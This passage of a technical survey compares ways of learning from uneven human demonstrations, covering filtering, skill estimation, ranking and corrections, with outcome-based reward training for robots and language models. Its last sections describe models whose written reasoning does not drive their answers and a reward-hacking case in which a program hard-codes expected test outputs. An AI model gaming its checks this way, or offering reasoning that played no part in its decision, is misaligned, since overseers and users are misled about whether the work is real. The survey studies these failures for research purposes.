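Filtering mostly undid the harm on Square. It helped much less on a task of putting a hammer in a drawer, where the policy started at 24.7% success. Adding demonstrations from one operator lowered this to 8%, and adding those from another lowered it to 4%. Filtering raised the first figure only to 12% and left the second unchanged. When Gandhi and colleagues tried networks with memory on this task, one of these two operators' demonstrations no longer did any harm, but the other's still cut success from 43.3% to 8.7%. Memory had worked well with hundreds of robomimic demonstrations, but it did not reliably prevent harm here,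 with 25 demonstrations to start from and five added.

### Feedback while people record

Filtering wastes the work that went into the demonstrations it removes, so Gandhi and colleagues also used their measure to guide operators during recording. Each new operator first watched five runs in the original operator's style. While they controlled the robot, an indicator turned green for compatible actions and red for incompatible ones. If more than 5% of a demonstration was completely incompatible, the program rejected it, replayed the three worst passages and showed a similar moment from the original data.

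| Task | Original policy | Added data, no feedback | Added data, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut (simulated) | 13.3% | 9.6% | 15.7% |
| Hammer (simulated) | 24.7% | 20.8% | 31.8% |
| Tipping a fried egg onto a plate (real robot) | 60% | 30% | 85% |

New operators made the policy worse on every task without feedback, but improved it with feedback. Filtering the unguided demonstrations afterwards hardly helped in the two simulated tasks, giving 9.7% and 22.0%. Filtering can only remove data, whereas guided operators record usable demonstrations instead.

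The egg result is striking but comes from only four people, each of whom recorded five demonstrations without feedback and then five with it, so some of the improvement may come from practice. The hammer study used the same order and also had only four participants. By contrast, the round-nut study randomly assigned sixteen people to one of the two conditions and found a smaller difference.

The feedback also steers later operators towards the way the first one did the task. In an example from Gandhi and colleagues, if the first operator pours the cereal before the milk, the program will mark anyone who starts with the milk as incompatible. This is harmless if nobody minds which order the robot uses, but if people do mind, one person's preference ends up looking like the agreed way to do the task.

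### Different speeds along the same path

In robomimic, the less skilled operators took longer to finish the tasks. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* that differences in speed can make demonstrations conflict even when everyone moves along the same path. Many robot policies predict a fixed number of future movements together, called an action chunk, from the current camera images. Suppose a chunk lasts one second, and two operators reach for a slice of bread along the same line, one at 6 cm per second and the other at 10. The policy has to learn both a chunk that ends after 6 cm and one that ends after 10 from identical images.

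Shi and colleagues rejected two simple repairs. Setting every movement to the same speed would spoil tasks such as pushing in a plug, which needs a slow phase for lining it up, or pouring, which needs a pause. Stretching all demonstrations of a task to the same total length would not work either, because people slow down at different points. Their method instead works out a typical speed for each situation:

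1. It measures the speed of every recorded chunk by how far the robot's hands move during it.
2. A small network learns to predict that speed from the camera images, using squared error. The part that processes images stays fixed, so that the network learns a typical speed for similar images instead of memorising individual recordings.
3. For each training example, the method finds the stretch of the recording whose total movement comes closest to the predicted amount. The stretch can be between half and one and a half times the normal length of a chunk.
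4. It compresses or expands this stretch to the normal length and trains the policy on the result.

In the bread example, the predicted speed is 8 cm per second. The method takes 1.33 seconds of the slow recording and 0.8 seconds of the fast one, and turns each into a one-second chunk that covers 8 cm. Squared error averages speeds, as it does steering, but a speed between two sensible speeds is usually sensible too. The method keeps the path the operator recorded, so an approach from the left remains an approach from the left.

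The tests used a large model trained first on a general collection of robot demonstrations and then on four tasks: pouring water, folding shorts, making a sandwich and wiping a table. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 1 based on the steps completed.

| Speed differences removed from | Average score |
|---|---|
| Neither stage | 0.46 |
| General training only | 0.49 |
| Task training only | 0.50 |
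| Both stages | 0.53 |

Removing the speed differences raised the score by 0.07 to 0.53, which Shi and colleagues report as a 15% improvement. The score also reached 0.53 when they kept the differences and increased the general collection from 100,000 to 250,000 demonstrations, so removing them had about the same effect as using two and a half times as much data. The comparison is rough because each average has a margin of 0.03 to 0.04. Pouring water improved most, from 0.20 to 0.32.

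The method also helped when there were few task demonstrations. A model trained on the full general collection scored 0.52 on the sandwich task and 0.53 on the table task with 15 speed-adjusted demonstrations, compared with 0.35 and 0.38 without the adjustment. It did better on both tasks with 60 adjusted demonstrations than with 120 unadjusted ones.

None of these runs varied the operators. Even a single operator varies in speed between attempts, so the results show that uneven speed is harmful, but not how much of it comes from having many operators. Shi and colleagues also did not test their view that differences in path are worth keeping. The method requires a robot that can follow the altered timing accurately, and does not suit tasks such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

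### Estimating how skilled each demonstrator is

Weighting demonstrators by skill is easy when someone has already rated them, as in robomimic, but most datasets have no ratings. Some methods therefore infer skill by comparing the demonstrators' actions.

ILEED, a method from 2022, allows a demonstrator to be good in some situations and poor in others. As Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, describe it, the method fits a good policy and each person's skill together and treats everything else a person does as a random choice. With $A$ possible actions, demonstrator $k$'s behaviour can be written as

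$$\pi_k(y \mid x) = e_k(x)\,\pi^*(y \mid x) + \frac{1 - e_k(x)}{A},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the good policy and $e_k(x)$ is the demonstrator's skill in situation $x$, between 0 and 1. The learner chooses $\pi^*$ and all the skills so that the recorded actions become as probable as possible.

Suppose that in one situation with four actions, two operators nearly always turn left and a third chooses each action about equally often. The best fit makes left the good action and gives the third operator a skill near 0 in that situation. Where the third operator agrees with the others, their skill will be high. But if the third operator always turns right in the first situation, the formula fits badly, because a steady habit does not look like random choice. The learner then has to include right in the good policy or treat a long run of identical choices as a coincidence.

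Pan and colleagues designed their own method, LEOS-IL, for faults that follow a pattern. It assumes that every demonstrator mixes the same good policy with the same faulty one, in different proportions. Suppose Ann acts well 80% of the time and Ben 20%, and they supply equal amounts of data. If an action belongs only to the good policy, about 80% of its appearances will be in Ann's records. If it belongs only to the faulty policy, about 80% will be in Ben's. Learning to guess who produced an action is then a way of sorting good actions from bad ones. The procedure is:

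1. Start with random guesses of each demonstrator's skill.
2. Train a network to predict who produced each recorded action. A formula based on the current skill estimates converts this prediction into a score, which is the probability that the action is good.
3. Re-estimate each person's skill as the share of their actions that score above 0.5, and repeat steps 2 and 3.
4. If all the skill estimates end up nearly the same, start again from new guesses.
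5. Ask an expert to check a few of the scored actions, and reverse all the scores if most of them are the wrong way round.
6. Train a policy by trial and error to earn high scores, while continuing to correct the scoring network.

Step 5 is necessary because the records would look the same if Ben were the skilled one and the two policies were swapped. Pan and colleagues used five expert checks and found that one worked about as well. The method therefore needs very little expert input, but it also requires a record of who produced each demonstration and a simulator or robot to practise on. With their settings, step 6 takes about three million practice steps.

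The tests of LEOS-IL used simulated walking and swimming robots and six artificial demonstrators, who acted well between 10% and 90% of the time. In the Ant task, the good policy scores about 6,770 points and the faulty one about 1,270. Plain cloning scored 1,342, ILEED 1,428 and LEOS-IL 6,085. When the demonstrators acted well only 5 to 15% of the time, LEOS-IL still scored 5,932. LEOS-IL had an advantage in this comparison because it was the only one of the three methods that practises in the simulator. But other methods that practised there and treated all the data alike also did poorly.

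LEOS-IL did not always match its best demonstrators. In HalfCheetah, another simulated runner, it scored 8,751 in the easier test, twice as much as the next-best method but less than the demonstrations' average of 9,989.

The developer also has to set, for step 6, the share of the data to treat as good. Pan and colleagues used the true share, which they knew because they had made the data. On Ant, setting the share too low did little harm, but when the true share was 10%, a setting of 20% cut the score from 5,932 to 1,757. Someone with real recordings would not know the true share, so a low setting is probably safer.

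### Ranking demonstrations to find a reward

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to score either one. In 2019 Daniel Brown and colleagues used this in T-REX, which starts from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. A network gives a reward $r$ to each moment, and the reward $R(\tau)$ of a whole demonstration $\tau$ is the sum. Training adjusts the network so that the better of two demonstrations, $\tau_j$, receives the higher total, using the probability

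$$P(\tau_j \text{ beats } \tau_i) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_j)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

A new policy then learns by trial and error to earn as much of this reward as it can.

The policy can outperform every demonstration because the reward keeps increasing beyond the best one. Suppose three recordings show a robot walking 2, 4 and 6 metres before it falls. A reward of one point per metre fits the ranking, and a policy that walks 10 metres scores higher than any demonstrator. This assumes that whatever distinguishes the good demonstrations from the poor ones continues to improve performance when taken further. If the robot also leaned further forward in the longer walks, a reward for leaning would fit the ranking equally well, but a policy that maximised it would make the robot fall over.

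D-REX, a later version, doesn't need the human ranking. It trains a clone, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the clone's actions, and assumes that the noisier runs are worse. That assumption usually holds, but the resulting ranking reflects how clumsily the task was done. If every demonstrator takes a needlessly long route, the least noisy runs will take it too and still rank highest.

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, cite the 2019 work as evidence that comparisons can let a policy improve on flawed demonstrations. They also note that learning a reward first and a policy afterwards makes training more complicated and less stable. In their view, comparisons are also limited because knowing that one action is better than another gives no information about the thousands of other actions a robot arm could take. A policy can rank the two correctly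 and still give high probability to a third that is bad.

### Treating a correction as a set of acceptable actions

Li and colleagues propose CLIC, a method that falls between copying an exact action and comparing two actions. A person watches the robot and steps in when it does something wrong, either taking over to show the right action or only indicating a direction, such as "further left" or "slower". Indicating a direction is less tiring than giving a full demonstration.

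Ordinary cloning turns each correction into an exact target. If a robot moves a cup at 10 cm per second and the teacher signals "slower", a cloning method might store 9 as the right speed. After several corrections the robot moves at 5, which the teacher accepts, but the old target of 9 is still in the data and pulls the speed back up. Engineers often discard all but the latest corrections to avoid this.

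CLIC works in three steps:

1. It converts each correction into the set of actions consistent with it. In the example, the first correction stands for every speed below 10.
2. It combines the sets from all the corrections given in similar situations. If the teacher later says "faster" when the cup moves at 3, the remaining range is 3 to 10.
3. It trains the policy to put its probability inside the combined set, without favouring the exact action that the teacher showed.

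The old correction stays true as the robot improves, so CLIC can keep it. The set also allows acceptable variation. By contrast, some cloning methods train the policy to rate the demonstrated action above a sample of alternatives, which penalises good alternatives just because the teacher chose something else.

CLIC assumes that the teacher can tell when an action is wrong and that a correction at least points in the right direction. Li and colleagues report that it matches leading methods when the teacher's actions are accurate and does much better than those methods when the actions are noisy, incomplete or only indicate a direction. It does not help with existing recordings, because it needs a person present while the robot acts.

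### Filtering by what the copy can do

A demonstration can be faultless and still be a bad one to copy. Chen, Lessing and colleagues (2025), in *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience*, give the example of a person who picks up a spoon by the edge of its bowl. The person manages it, but the spoon slips when a robot tries the same grip. Their method, Demo-SCORE, finds such demonstrations by letting the robot try:

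1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Let several versions of it, saved at different points in training, attempt the task, and record whether each attempt succeeds.
3. Train a small network to predict success or failure from the robot's position at each moment. Train one such network on the attempts of each earlier version, and keep the one that best predicts the results of the last version.
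4. Apply that network to every moment of each original demonstration and average its predictions. Discard the demonstrations whose average falls below a threshold.
5. Train a new policy on the rest.

The method assumes that the first policy reproduces all the strategies in the data, good and bad, so that its failures show which ones are unreliable. The policy also has to succeed sometimes, because step 3 can't distinguish successes from failures if every attempt fails.

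Chen and colleagues tested it on the Square task, using mixtures of demonstrations from robomimic's single human operator and from programmed strategies. All the demonstrations succeeded, and none had added noise. The average success rate was 79.9% after training on all the data and 94.4% after training on the filtered data. Adding the robot's own successful attempts to the full data, a common alternative, gave 88.2%. Filtering worked nearly as well with just ten attempts by each saved version, at 92.0%. Success fell further, to 88.5%, when the network in step 3 was not chosen by its predictions for a different version.

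On four tasks with a real two-armed robot, the success rate rose by 15 to 40 percentage points, with 30 attempts for each policy. In a longer task, filling a cup with jelly beans, the researchers combined 100 expert demonstrations with 124 from a crowd of operators. The robot never completed the task after training on all of them, but completed it 20% of the time after training on the filtered demonstrations.

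In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a socket, some of the discarded strategies were unreliable to imitate because the clone lacked information. Two of the three programs that demonstrated the task sometimes blocked the overhead camera with their arms. The programs still succeeded, but a clone that relied on the camera did not always have the view it needed. The filter could discard these demonstrations without identifying the cause, because it used only the fact that copies of them tended to fail.

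Demo-SCORE therefore measures how well a strategy suits a particular robot and policy, and is a poor measure of the demonstrator's skill. For example, it dropped demonstrations in which the operator approached a strawberry from above, but this approach was not a human error, and a robot with a better gripper might do well with the same recordings.

### Artificial faults and human habits

Some researchers create flawed demonstrations using random actions or a partly trained policy. Others record people of different ability and accept whatever faults and habits they show.

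When researchers build faults into the demonstrations, they can check exactly how well a method detects them. In the easier tests, Pan and colleagues found that their scoring network labelled over 99.9% of actions correctly, which they could calculate because they knew which policy had produced each action. Nobody could calculate that figure for robomimic, where the only labels are ratings of the operators.

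But methods that handle artificial faults well can fail on human ones. Mandlekar and colleagues tested BCQ, a method of offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded successes and failures to work out which of the recorded actions are worth taking. They ran it on a task of moving a drinks can from one bin to another:

| Source of the demonstrations | Plain clone | BCQ |
|---|---|---|
| Programs at different stages of training | 64.7% | 75.3% |
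| Six human operators | 86.0% | 62.7% |

An experimenter with only the first row would have recommended BCQ, but the second row favoured cloning. BCQ struggled even with a deliberately simple human dataset, in which one operator recorded a success and a failure from each of 100 starting positions. In the failures, the can landed outside the bin. BCQ had the labels and succeeded 44.7% of the time, while plain cloning succeeded 64.0% of the time without them.

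The artificial faults in these studies also leave out much of what makes people differ. Random actions resemble slips of the hand, which are easily outweighed by correct actions in other demonstrations. Pan and colleagues' faulty policy is more realistic because it repeats the same mistakes, but all six demonstrators use the same policy and differ only in how often they follow it. Real operators each have their own faults, and they also differ in habits that are not faults.

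That matters especially for LEOS-IL, whose training signal is who produced each action. In the simulated data, a demonstrator's identity carries information only about quality, but with real people it also reflects habits. A network could recognise the pianist with small hands by the stretch she avoids, and mark her fingering as good or bad depending on which group of demonstrators she was in. A few expert checks can reveal that all the scores are reversed, but not that they measure style rather than quality.

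Gandhi and colleagues' filter has a similar weakness, because it counts a departure from the first operator in a familiar situation as incompatible, whether or not it works. Demo-SCORE avoids this by filtering according to results, so it keeps an unusual habit that the robot can reproduce. However, the robot must first fail a few dozen times.

Even robomimic does not separate skill from style, because its best operators are also few and consistent. A cleaner experiment would have several equally skilled operators each demonstrate the task twice from the same starting positions. It would then compare a policy trained on one operator's demonstrations with a policy trained on the same number of demonstrations from all the operators. The repeated recordings would show how much of the variation occurs within each operator's own demonstrations.

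### What filtering costs in unusual situations

A filter that raises the average success rate can still make a robot worse at something rare. Suppose a cup stands upright in 95 of 100 demonstrations and lies on its side in the other five. A policy trained on all 100 has seen few fallen cups and usually fails with them. A network trained on that policy's attempts learns to associate the arm positions used to reach a fallen cup with failure, so the filter may remove the five demonstrations that show how to handle one. The filter would have rated the same five as reliable if there had been more like them.

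Chen and colleagues want the best performance on one task, so they accept that their method may narrow the range of situations a policy can handle. They recommend the method for the last stage of training and advise against it for the general stage. In their tests, the filter removed between 16% and 67% of the Square demonstrations, depending on the mixture. Removing short passages instead of whole demonstrations worked almost as well (93.4% against 94.4%) and would preserve the useful parts of a long recording.

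Such a loss could easily go unnoticed in their success rates. A situation that makes up 2% of cases will come up about five times in 256 simulated attempts and probably not at all in 30 attempts with a real robot. If a policy lost all ability to handle that situation, its success rate would drop by 2 points, which a gain of 15 points elsewhere would hide.

Shi and colleagues' work gives some idea of how much narrower data can lower scores. They compared three general training sets of the same size. The set that sampled recordings from every task in the collection led to an average score of 0.46. The set limited to the tasks most relevant to the final tests led to 0.36, and the set limited to a tenth of the settings, such as particular kitchens and tables, led to 0.33. These losses of 0.10 and 0.13 are larger than the 0.07 that the same model gained from even speeds. The sets differ in tasks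 and places rather than in the quality of the demonstrations, so a filter that discards poor recordings evenly across situations would not necessarily lower scores nearly as much.

Gandhi and colleagues accept any demonstration in an unfamiliar situation. This offers some protection, since a clumsy demonstration with a fallen cup is better than none, but it also admits real mistakes where there is little other data to offset them. A developer can check whether filtering has harmed the policy by setting aside the rare situations beforehand and testing the policy on them separately, before and after filtering.

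## Training comparisons between copying experts and rewarding checked outcomes

Demo-SCORE used a robot's successes and failures to choose which demonstrations to copy. A developer can also train on such results directly. The system makes its own attempts, a program or a person checks each result, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. For language models, this outcome-based training is usually called "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", and it uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as arithmetic and computer code.

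### One update with four attempts

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a widely used procedure called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question:

1. The model writes a group of $G$ attempts.
2. A checker gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The procedure works out each attempt's advantage, which is how far its reward $r_i$ lies above or below the group's average $\bar{r}$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

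$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}.$$

4. It adjusts the network so that attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and attempts with a negative advantage become less so.

Two safeguards keep the changes small. One limits how far a single update can move a token's probability, and the other penalises the model for differing from a fixed earlier version.

Suppose the question is to solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$, and the model only ever writes four different attempts, each a quarter of the time. It writes each of them once. Two are right, so the average reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1 and −1. If the step multiplies the weight of the right attempts by 1.22 and divides the weight of the wrong ones by the same amount, the probabilities change as follows:

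| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factoring | 2 and 3 | 1 | +1 | 25% | 30% |
| Quadratic formula | 2 and 3 | 1 | +1 | 25% | 30% |
| Factoring with a sign error | −2 and −3 | 0 | −1 | 25% | 20% |
| Guess | 1 and 6 | 0 | −1 | 25% | 20% |

One update raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 60%. If only one of four attempts had been right, its advantage would have been 1.73 and each wrong attempt's would have been −0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

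Leaving out the safeguards and an adjustment for length, the update increases

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x).$$

Behaviour cloning increases the same kind of sum, but each $y_i$ is something a person wrote and each weight is 1.

### Why differences in method stop mattering

The two correct attempts in the table get the same advantage, although they share little text. Training a clone on a student who factored would make the formula less probable. With outcome-based reward, the developer does not need to know whether two experts disagree because of taste, habit or a slip, as long as the experts agree on what counts as a correct result.

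The model may still end up with a single method. If it factors 40% of the time and uses the formula 10% of the time, factoring appears four times as often among the successes, so training reinforces it more and the gap tends to widen. That suits someone who wants a correct answer, but not a teacher who wants to show several methods.

Rewarding checked outcomes can also correct an error that most demonstrators share. If experts get a question right only 25% of the time, a model that reproduces their distribution of answers has about a 90% chance of getting it right at least once in eight independent attempts, and training then reinforces that answer. The model must still vary its answers for this to work, and the correction helps with new questions only if it generalises to them.

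Outcome-based reward cannot supply missing information, but it can train a policy to make better use of the information it has. In the drone example, where the footage did not show the brake light, a policy trained in a simulator with a reward of 1 for each correct choice would learn never to brake. It would be right more often than the clone, but if failing to brake is the worse mistake, the developer has to build that into the reward.

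### Go without human games

The board game Go provided an early large comparison. In 2016, the program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. DeepMind had first trained a network to predict human experts' moves, then refined it by rewarding wins. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

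AlphaGo Zero does not use groups of attempts. Its network takes a board position and produces a probability $p_a$ for each move $a$ and an estimate $v$ of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore how the game might continue, and arrives at its own probabilities $q_a$, which usually favour stronger moves. The program plays against itself this way, and training then reduces

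$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a q_a \log p_a,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. (The full formula also includes a small penalty on large network weights.) The second term is the same log-loss as in behaviour cloning. The network is still copying, but it copies the search program's choices instead of a person's, and those choices improve as the network gets better at predicting who will win.

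For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design as the self-trained AlphaGo Zero's to predict moves in a collection of human games. It predicted the moves of human professionals better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, and it played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

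During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several standard human sequences for playing in the corners, and later preferred previously unknown variations. Anyone scoring the program by its agreement with professionals would have counted those variations as errors.

Go is an unusually favourable case for rewarding checked outcomes, because the rules determine the winner exactly and the program could play 4.9 million games in three days. Much of the program's strength also came from searching during play. A larger version was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, on a scale where a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 75% of their games.

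### DeepSeek-R1 and human-written reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek applied outcome-based reward to a language model in 2025. According to Ke, Jiao and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning*, one motive for such work is that paying people to write out their reasoning step by step is too expensive.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base without supervised fine-tuning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), simple rules gave one reward for a correct result and another for using the required format. A program checked each result by comparing the answer with the known one or running the code. DeepSeek claimed that a model could learn to reason this way without human-written reasoning to copy. In a passage that Ke and colleagues quote, the company says habits such as going back over earlier steps arose "spontaneously".

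The comparison with AlphaGo Zero is limited because AlphaGo Zero started from random moves, whereas DeepSeek-V3-Base had already learned from a large body of text. That text contains a great deal of human reasoning, even if nobody collected it as demonstrations for the task. The result is therefore evidence that a model can learn to reason without solutions written for that purpose, but not that it can do so without any human examples.

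R1-Zero also had faults that its rewards did not penalise. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek's remedy, used for the released model, brought demonstrations back:

1. Collect thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, readable style, and fine-tune the base model on them.
2. Train with outcome-based reward on reasoning tasks, adding a reward for keeping to one language.
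3. Let the model write many answers, keep the best, mix them with material on other tasks to make about 800,000 examples, and fine-tune on those.
4. Train by reward again on all kinds of tasks, this time adding rewards based on human preferences.

Step 3 is also supervised fine-tuning, but its reasoning examples are selected from the model's own outputs. The process therefore still relied heavily on behaviour cloning, but much less on human solutions to the reasoning problems.

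### Arithmetic and medical questions

DeepSeek's account does not isolate the effect of replacing copying with reward. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) make a more direct comparison in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same models on the same kinds of questions in three ways: by SFT on written solutions, by a reward for correct answers, and by a reward inferred from the written solutions. The table gives the share of new questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly on one attempt.

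| Questions | Who wrote the solutions | SFT | Inferred reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | People | 70.1% | 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Medical exams (MedReason) | ChatGPT | 65.4% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Mixed academic subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Language models | 48.1% | 48.5% | 53.5% |

Outcome reward beat SFT by 18.9 points on arithmetic but only 3.8 on medicine. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the medical gap would be doubtful on its own. However, Fanconi and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other models, and outcome reward beat SFT in all nine cases. The gaps were 15 to 19 points on arithmetic, 3 to 4 on medicine and 1 to 5 on the mixed subjects.

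One plausible reason for the difference is that a model can improve at arithmetic by working more carefully, while a medical question may depend on a fact it never learned. Rewards can train a model to use what it knows, but they do not supply missing facts, such as the name of a drug. On multiple-choice exams, a model can also guess correctly, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as a well-reasoned answer.

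People vary more in how they write than a single model does, which might explain the large gap in arithmetic, where people wrote the solutions. The comparison cannot show this because the subject changes along with the author, and the medical and academic results do not test human disagreement. A proper test would give several people the same arithmetic problems, train one model on one person's solutions and another on everyone's, and check whether outcome reward's advantage grows with the number of authors.

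### A reward inferred from the solutions

The middle column of the table needs no separate answer key. Fanconi and colleagues train a second network, the critic, to tell good reasoning from bad. The good examples are the demonstrations, along with any attempts by the model that reach the same final answer as the demonstration. The bad examples are attempts that reach a different answer, and copies of the demonstrations with errors added, such as a changed number or a plus turned into a minus. If the critic gives a piece of text probability $D$ of being good, its reward is

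$$\log D - \log(1 - D),$$

which is positive when $D$ is above a half. The model trains on this reward with GRPO while the critic goes on learning.

This is close to an outcome check, since the demonstrator's final answer serves as the answer key. When Fanconi and colleagues removed the comparison of answers in a test with a smaller model, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 56% to 31%. The method therefore uses the demonstrator's answer and mostly ignores the steps that led to it. If that answer is wrong, the method will reward the same wrong answer.

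### When every attempt fails

GRPO learns from differences within a group, so it learns nothing when all the attempts succeed or all fail. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of an uninformative group is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight attempts at a question is uninformative if all of them succeed or all of them fail. The chance of this is under 1% for a question the model gets right half the time and 92% for one it gets right once in a hundred. Developers often discard uninformative groups and try again, but at a success rate of 1% it takes about 13 groups to get a useful one.

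Deng and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a thousand hard questions, for which DeepSeek-R1 had written solutions. Training with outcome reward barely changed the model's average score on four sets of mathematics questions, while training it to copy the solutions made it much worse.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on R1's full reasoning | 16.6% |
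| SFT on R1's final written solutions | 16.3% |
| Outcome reward | 24.5% |
| SFT on the written solutions, then outcome reward | 17.4% |
| Reward for similarity to each expert step | 27.6% |
| Similarity reward, then outcome reward | 28.3% |

Their own method, in the last two rows, is a hybrid of demonstration and reward. It cuts each written solution into steps and gives the model the question and the expert's earlier steps. The model reasons freely and then writes the next step. A program compares that step with the expert's and gives the reward

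$$R = \frac{2M}{T},$$

where $M$ is the length of the matching text and $T$ the combined length of the two steps. If the expert's step has 40 characters, the model's has 60 and 30 match, the reward is $60/100 = 0.6$. The free reasoning does not affect the score. Four attempts at a step can all be wrong and still earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, so GRPO has something to learn from.

The improvement over the untrained model is modest, and one of the published averages is wrong. Deng and colleagues report 27.6% for the similarity reward, but the seven scores they list for it average 26.9%. Two of the tests also have so few questions that one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

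Rewarding similarity to the expert brings back some of the problems with copying. If the expert begins by factoring, a model that begins with the formula gets a low reward for a good step. The harm is probably greatest at the start, because a few of the expert's steps are enough to settle the approach. A single model wrote all the solutions in this experiment, so the results do not show how well the training method works when experts disagree.

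Deng and colleagues also tested the method on software repair, using 5,000 demonstrations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to repair, the model fixed 14.8% of the problems, up from 5.8% before training. A model that another team had fine-tuned by copying fixed 8.4%, but the two teams used different sets of demonstrations, which may explain part of the gap between the two trained models.

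### Robots that practise after imitation

The simplest way to add reward after imitation is to let the robot attempt the task, keep the successful attempts and train on them as further demonstrations. The third step of DeepSeek's process uses the same idea. This method gives successes a weight of 1 and failures a weight of 0, whereas GRPO also makes failures less likely. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with the square nut, adding the robot's successes helped, but using its attempts to filter the original demonstrations helped more.

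Practice is slower and more laborious for robots than for language models, because someone has to put the parts back after each attempt and judge whether it worked. Pan and colleagues' method needed about three million practice steps, which take little time in simulation but would take a real robot more than 80 hours at ten actions per second. Practice is also slow in software repair, where a program's tests have to be run after every attempt, and Deng and colleagues say that developers in that field have mostly relied on SFT.

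When the result can't be checked automatically, researchers can train a policy on a substitute reward. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, combine a reward for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from the expert's, a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, and a bonus for reaching situations that a model trained on the demonstrations fails to predict. The last bonus pushes the policy beyond what the expert did. The paper reports that policies trained with only a few demonstrations scored higher than the expert on Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

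A bonus for novelty, unlike a checked result, need not be connected to the task. In a video game, staying alive and seeing new levels often go together with a high score. But a robot arm that seeks surprising situations might throw the nut across the room. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that curiosity-based methods may pursue a goal the demonstrations do not imply, so their own method keeps the reward for resembling the expert.

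### Right answers from unsound reasoning

If two errors in a solution cancel out, the final answer is right and every token receives the same positive advantage, including the errors. Outcome-based reward therefore does not directly favour sound reasoning. Two studies from 2026 measured how the written reasoning changes as accuracy rises.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on 40 kinds of puzzle. To find out whether the model used its reasoning, they cut the text off after each token and looked at how probable the final answer already was. With $p_k$ as that probability after $k$ of the $T$ tokens, their measure is

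$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is a measure of the difference between two probabilities (0 if they are equal). If the model would give its answer with probability 0.95 before writing a word and 0.95 at the end, the reasoning made no difference and the score is near 0. A second measure tests whether another model, shown only the reasoning with the answer removed, gives the same answer as when it can also see the question.

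Outcome-based training lowered the first measure on 19 of the 40 tasks and the second on 17. On 18 tasks, the first measure ended below 0.1. For tasks that ended with low scores on both, the researchers trained the model to answer without reasoning and got similar or better accuracy, so the reasoning had contributed little to accuracy. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. The measures assess only whether the model relies on its reasoning and whether someone else could follow it to an answer, not whether the reasoning is correct.

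Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, checked correctness using chess. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 10,000 analyses that a program had written in a fixed format from the output of the chess engine Stockfish. Each analysis compares several moves, gives the chance of winning after each and then picks one. They then trained the model on chess puzzles, rewarding either the best move alone or both the best move and correct claims in the analysis.

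| | SFT only | Then reward for the move | Then reward for the move and the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the best move | 21.2% | 53.4% | 53.6% |
| Average error in the claimed chance of winning | 0.310 | 0.452 | 0.218 |
| Chosen move is the one the analysis rates highest | 96.1% | 72.1% | 97.8% |

When the move was the only training target, the model found the best move more than twice as often, but its analysis became less accurate. In over a quarter of positions, it recommended a move that its own analysis did not rate highest. Rewarding the claims repaired the analysis without lowering move accuracy. Move accuracy hardly rose, though, which suggests the model was choosing its moves largely without the written analysis, as in many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles.

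This may not matter for a chess program, but a doctor who reads a model's reasoning before accepting its diagnosis could be misled by text that looks like a justification but had no part in the decision.

### Rewards that a system can exploit

Outcome-based training increases whatever the checker measures. Suppose a developer rewards programs that pass five tests. Three genuine attempts at the task fail, and a fourth program passes because it contains only the five expected outputs. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, the highest possible in a group of four, although it would fail on any other input. This is called reward hacking. A model trained to imitate programmers would seldom do this, because programmers seldom write such programs.

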